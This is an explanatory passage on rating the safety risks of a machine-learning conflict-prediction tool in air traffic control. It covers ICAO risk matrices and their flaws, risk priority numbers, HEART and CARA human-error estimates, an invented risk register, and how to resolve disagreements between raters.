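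A usable scenario for drift might start with an airspace redesign, after which aircraft descend earlier than in the tool's training data. The tool fails to warn of a conflict, the controller also misses it, the ordinary conflict alert comes too late, and the two aircraft pass within two miles of each other. Staff can look for evidence for each step. They also have to state the exposure, such as a year of traffic at one centre, because an event that is rare per flight can still happen often over a year.

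### The severity and likelihood matrix

Aviation organisations usually rate a scenario with a risk matrix. ICAO's example has five levels of severity and five of likelihood. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft, "hazardous" includes serious injuries and large reductions in safety margins, and "major" includes serious incidents. "Frequent" events have happened many times, while "extremely improbable" ones are almost inconceivable. Each combination has a code and falls into one of three zones:

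| Likelihood | A, catastrophic | B, hazardous | C, major | D, minor | E, negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4, occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3, remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2, improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
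| 1, extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

An occasional event with hazardous consequences has the code 4B. This risk is intolerable, so staff have to reduce it immediately or stop the activity. Managers may accept a tolerable risk, and an acceptable risk needs no further measures. ICAO also tells raters to consider how reliable their data are.

These tables are examples for organisations to adapt, so the same level can mean very different things. In ICAO's wording, level 3 is an event that has occurred rarely, but in a customised table in ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), it means about once a week, or one flight in 10,000.

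### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) proved that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If risk means likelihood times severity, all combinations with the same risk lie on a curve. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curves cut across them, and a cell can contain risks that are smaller than some in a lower-rated cell beside it.

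For example, suppose an air traffic service defines "occasional" as 10 to 100 events in ten years, "remote" as one to ten, and "hazardous" as one to ten serious injuries per event. One kind of event happens 11 times in ten years and causes an average of 1.1 serious injuries each time, or about 12 in total. Another happens nine times and causes nine each time, or 81 in total. The first is rated intolerable (code 4B) and the second tolerable (code 3B), although the second injures almost seven times as many people.

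The errors get worse when severe events are rare and frequent events are mild. The next table uses a simpler matrix, with likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if only one is above 0.5, and "high" if both are.

| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
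| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The matrix ranks the largest of the three risks last. According to a summary of Cox's argument on the blog Eight to Late (2009), a random ranking would do better than a matrix when likelihood falls as severity rises. Air traffic risks tend to follow that pattern because nuisance alerts are common and mostly harmless, while collisions are very rare and catastrophic.

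Careless design causes further errors. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. ICAO's example does meet one of Cox's conditions, that no cell in the top zone shares an edge with a cell in the bottom zone.

Talbot (2018) acknowledges that matrices have many limitations but defends them because they keep a workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and prompt a discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. ICAO adds that a matrix costs little and needs no software. These are good reasons to use one in a meeting, but they don't answer Cox's objection to using it for the final ranking. A matrix can still separate two equally severe events if one happens every week and the other once a century. It is least reliable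 for ranking risks in neighbouring cells, where staff most often need help.

The 2021 paper *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Air traffic services rarely have enough data on a machine-learning tool to produce a precise distribution. But they can estimate a rough range for each risk, rank the risks by those ranges, and use the matrix only to display the result.

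### Risk priority numbers and silent drift

Failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part, often ends by giving each failure a risk priority number. Staff score the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability, where 10 means they would almost certainly not detect it in time. They multiply the three scores to get a number between 1 and 1,000.

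However, the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. Suppose failure A scores 8 for severity and 3 for occurrence, failure B scores 4 and 5, and both score 5 for detectability. The product is 120 for A and 100 for B. If the organisation relabels the fifth level of occurrence as 7, the levels are still in the same order and neither failure has changed, but B's product rises to 140, which is higher than A's.

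Detectability still matters, especially for silent drift. If drift causes many false warnings, controllers will complain within days. If it reduces the number of alerts, as in the earlier example, nobody may notice for months.

The time until someone finds and fixes a fault is a more useful measure than a rank, because staff can multiply it by the number of missed conflicts the fault adds per day to get the total. A noisy fault that adds two missed conflicts a day for three days causes six, while a silent fault that adds only 0.2 a day for six months causes about 36.

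### Estimating human error with HEART and CARA

Most scenarios include a step at which a person might fail, for example by not responding to a true warning. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely such failures are. One of the most widely used is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985.

An analyst first chooses the type of task, which comes with a nominal error probability for good conditions. She then picks the conditions that make errors more likely, each of which has a maximum multiplier, and judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. With multipliers m and proportions a,

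error probability = nominal probability × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an inexperienced controller has to answer a true warning among many false ones. The nominal probability is 0.003. The multiplier for inexperience is 3, and the analyst thinks half of the effect applies, which gives (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The multiplier for a poor signal-to-noise ratio is 10, and she applies one fifth, which gives (10 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8. The result is

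0.003 × 2 × 2.8 = 0.017,

or about one unanswered warning in 60.

Both multipliers appear in a 2003 review of human error methods by HFIDTC, a British defence research centre. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) checked the multipliers against newer research and left these two unchanged. The nominal value of 0.003 fits less well, because in HEART it applies to changing a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking, which only roughly resembles answering a warning. Treating false warnings as "noise" is also the analyst's interpretation.

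The proportions are also a matter of judgement. Another analyst who applied the whole effect of inexperience and three fifths of the effect of noise would get 0.058, more than three times as high. HFIDTC criticises HEART for giving analysts little guidance on these choices and for ignoring interactions between conditions. For example, a newcomer may cope worse with false warnings than a veteran.

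HEART has some validity for the tasks on which researchers have tested it. HFIDTC describes a study of HEART and two similar methods in which 23 of 30 assessors made estimates that correlated significantly with real error rates. But a correlation shows that assessors can tell more error-prone tasks from less error-prone ones, not that their probability estimates are accurate.

CARA (Controller Action Reliability Assessment) is a version of HEART for air traffic control, with the same formula but its own tasks and multipliers. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) set out its technical basis in *CARA*. *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, by Gibson and Kirwan, lists a multiplier of 20 for unfamiliarity and inadequate training or experience, compared with HEART's 3 for inexperience. CARA has no condition for a poor signal-to-noise ratio, and the nearest, unreliable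 instrumentation, has a multiplier of only 1.6. As before, the table applies half of the experience effect and one fifth of the instrumentation effect.

| Method and task | Nominal probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HEART, following a procedure with some checking | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| CARA, routine traffic management | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| CARA, answering a unique and trusted alert with sound and light | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
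| CARA, responding to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | Above 1 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last result means either that the method has broken down or that the controller would almost certainly miss the change. The choice of task therefore matters more than anything the analyst decides about experience or noise. CARA's low figure for alerts also assumes that controllers trust the alert, and alert fatigue erodes that trust. CARA lists "trust in system" among its conditions but gives it no multiplier.

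CARA's numbers have other weaknesses. Gibson and Kirwan call the 0.003 for routine traffic management a "holding value" until better data are available. They took the multipliers from existing methods rather than from measurements of controllers, and planned to validate them later. CARA was still useful in one of the three safety cases they tried it in, because it showed how much a dedicated alarm with sound and light could improve controllers' response.

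The basis is weaker still for AI tools. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and found only 180 that met their criteria. They conclude that the effects exist but that their size is still uncertain. They excluded studies that measured reaction time instead of errors, so their review provides little evidence about slow responses, one of the main signs of alert fatigue.

HEART also has no multiplier for the probabilistic information that learned tools give controllers. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, studied a proposed tool that predicts when a pilot will abandon a landing. An ordinary conflict alert gives a definite warning, but this tool gives a probability, and Humm and Abate ask how a controller should interpret 80% as opposed to 85% or 99%. An expert interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad worried that controllers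 might not know the source of the information on their screens, which would add to their uncertainty.

For AI tools, HEART is therefore most useful as a checklist of conditions and a first guess that should be replaced with measurements as soon as possible. If controllers in a simulator leave 3 of 60 true warnings unanswered, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. That interval is wide, but it comes from controllers using the tool being assessed. It includes HEART's 1.7%, so these results would neither confirm nor refute the calculation.

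### A register for a conflict-prediction tool

A risk register is a table of an organisation's risk scenarios, ratings and actions. The example below is for an invented control centre that uses a machine-learning tool to predict conflicts up to ten minutes ahead, with the ordinary conflict alert as a further defence. The centre plans to redesign its airspace next year.

Every scenario ends in a serious loss of separation, in which two aircraft pass at less than half the required distance. The centre rates this as hazardous. It defines "occasional" as one to ten times a year, "remote" as once in one to ten years, "improbable" as once in 10 to 100 years, and "extremely improbable" as anything rarer.

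Staff estimate the likelihood step by step. Suppose the centre has 1,000 conflicts a year between descending aircraft, and the tool normally misses 5% of them. After the redesign it might miss 10% to 20%, which would add 50 to 150 missed conflicts if the fault lasted all year. The table compares drift alone with a joint scenario in which drift occurs while many controllers are new and false warnings have made them slower to respond to any alert.

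| Step | Drift alone | Joint scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Extra conflicts the tool would miss in a full year | 50–150 | 50–150 |
| Time until staff find and fix the fault | 1–3 months | 1–3 months |
| Share of these conflicts that controllers overlook | 5–20% | 20–40% |
| Share of those that the conflict alert fails to resolve in time | 5–10% | 10–30% |
| Serious losses of separation a year | 0.03–0.26 | 0.2–1.7 |

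For drift alone, multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.01 losses a year, and multiplying all the highest gives 0.75. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because the four estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. For a narrower range, staff take the ratio of the highest to the lowest value in each row (3, 3, 4 and 2), square the logarithms of the ratios, add them up and take the square root. The result is the logarithm of 9, so the top of the narrower range is nine times the bottom. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is still 0.09, so the range is 0.03 to 0.26 losses a year. If one optimistic person made all four estimates, the errors are not independent and the wider range is safer.

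The register has five entries. The evidence is invented, and staff would estimate the other three likelihoods in the same way.

| Entry | Scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model drift | After the redesign, the tool misjudges a descent and gives no warning, and the controller overlooks the conflict | Replay of traffic from before and after the last redesign |
| Data limitation | Nobody enters a clearance to climb that a controller gave by radio. The tool predicts no conflict, and the controller has forgotten the aircraft above | In a sample of voice recordings, 12% of clearances never reached the computer |
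| Alert fatigue | A busy controller dismisses a true warning because most earlier ones were useless | In a simulator, controllers left 3 of 60 true warnings unanswered |
| Controller experience | A controller new to the sector accepts a forecast that a veteran would have doubted | In a simulator, newcomers caught 12 of 20 planted errors and veterans 17 of 20 |
| Joint scenario | After the redesign, the tool misses a conflict. The controller is new, overlooks it, and is slow to answer the conflict alert after weeks of false warnings | The estimates in the previous table, with no direct test |

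| Entry | Severity and likelihood | Confidence | Re-rate when | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | Hazardous, once in 4 to 34 years | Medium | A new model version or route change is due | Test the tool on simulated traffic for the new routes before the redesign |
| Data limitation | Hazardous, once in 2 to 20 years | Medium | More than 15% of clearances are missing, or another sector adopts the tool | Collect clearances automatically |
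| Alert fatigue | Hazardous, once in 1 to 20 years | Low | Warnings per controller per hour rise by a quarter | Have experts review the most frequent warnings and remove the useless ones |
| Controller experience | Hazardous, once in 5 to 50 years | Low | Newcomers work over a quarter of a sector's hours | Train newcomers with planted errors before they work alone |
| Joint scenario | Hazardous, from once in 4.5 years to 1.7 times a year | Low | The redesign date or the roster changes | Postpone the redesign until most newcomers know their sectors |

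The range shows how far off the estimate could be if the scenario is right. The confidence rating reflects how good the evidence is and whether the scenario leaves something out. Confidence is low for controller experience because the gap between newcomers and veterans could easily be due to chance with only 20 planted errors each.

The four single-factor entries are tolerable on ICAO's matrix, but the joint entry ranges up to 4B, which is intolerable. A centre that rated only the single factors would therefore have seen no urgent problem. ICAO warns that matrices deal badly with combinations of risks, and a separate entry for the combination is a simple way around that. The joint likelihood applies only to a year in which the conditions coincide. The centre can choose when to redesign its airspace, so the easiest remedy is probably to avoid doing so in a year when the other conditions are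 present.

The centre should lower a rating only after it has completed the action. In ICAO's example, a risk that depends on training stays at its old level until the last person has been trained. A full register would also record who identified each risk, when, and who is responsible for the action.

A new model version is a reason to re-rate every entry, not only the one for drift. Another expert interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad pointed out that each round of training or fine-tuning can create new hazards. If a new version gives different warnings, the old simulator results on alert fatigue and controller experience may no longer apply.

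### When two raters disagree

ICAO acknowledges that different users of a matrix may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. A safety engineer and a supervisor at the invented centre could easily do so for the drift scenario:

| Step | Engineer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra conflicts missed in a full year | 100 | 150 |
| Time until staff find and fix the fault | 1 week | 6 months |
| Share that controllers overlook | 10% | 20% |
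| Share that the conflict alert fails to resolve in time | 5% | 10% |
| Serious losses of separation | Once in 104 years | 1.5 a year |
| Rating | 1B, acceptable | 4B, intolerable |

If the supervisor and the engineer compared only the codes, they might settle on a middle code that no evidence supports. Comparing the separate steps shows where they disagree. The supervisor's estimate is 156 times the engineer's. A factor of 26 comes from the time needed to find and fix the fault, and the other three steps together account for a factor of six.

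The centre can test that step by adding artificial drift to recorded traffic, running the monitoring system on it, and measuring how long it takes to raise an alarm and how long the repair would take. Suppose the total is five weeks. If their other estimates stay the same, the engineer's estimate becomes one serious loss of separation in 21 years and the supervisor's becomes one in three and a half years. The codes are then 2B and 3B, which are both tolerable. The two estimates still differ by a factor of six, but the difference no longer changes what the centre should do.

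Raters may also disagree because they have different outcomes in mind. For example, the supervisor might choose "catastrophic" because he or she is thinking of a collision, while the engineer chooses "hazardous" because he or she is thinking of a loss of separation. Both outcomes belong in the register, but as separate entries with separate likelihoods, because most losses of separation don't end in a collision. A common mistake is to combine the severity of a collision with the likelihood of a loss of separation, which makes the risk look far greater than it is.

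A shared scale prevents some disputes. FAA policy requires a team from several parts of the agency to use the policy's matrices unless all the organisations involved agree on another method. ICAO recommends that a team that includes operational staff do the rating, rather than one person. For an AI tool, the team also needs people who know how the model works, but they should not rate it alone. Some of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees said that AI designers from other industries don't always realise how much rare cases matter in aviation. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) has a section on preparing and convening such teams.

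Raters should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer. They should also do this before anyone discusses the cost of the remedies. ICAO reports that assessors have found staff adjusting definitions or data until a risk was in the green zone, which required no action.

Once the team has rated every entry, it should compare the ratings to find inconsistencies. ICAO gives the example of a company that rates unstable landing approaches as less risky than untrained catering staff. Comparing the ratings can reveal that the raters misunderstood the scale, even when they all agree.

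If a disagreement remains and would change the decision, the register should contain both estimates and the reasons for them, so that the manager who accepts the risk knows the experts disagree. Until there is better evidence, the centre can act on the more cautious estimate where that causes little disruption, for example by switching off the tool's predictions for descending aircraft during the first weeks after the redesign. But that removes useful warnings as well as bad ones, so the team has to use the same method to rate the risks of operating without the tool.
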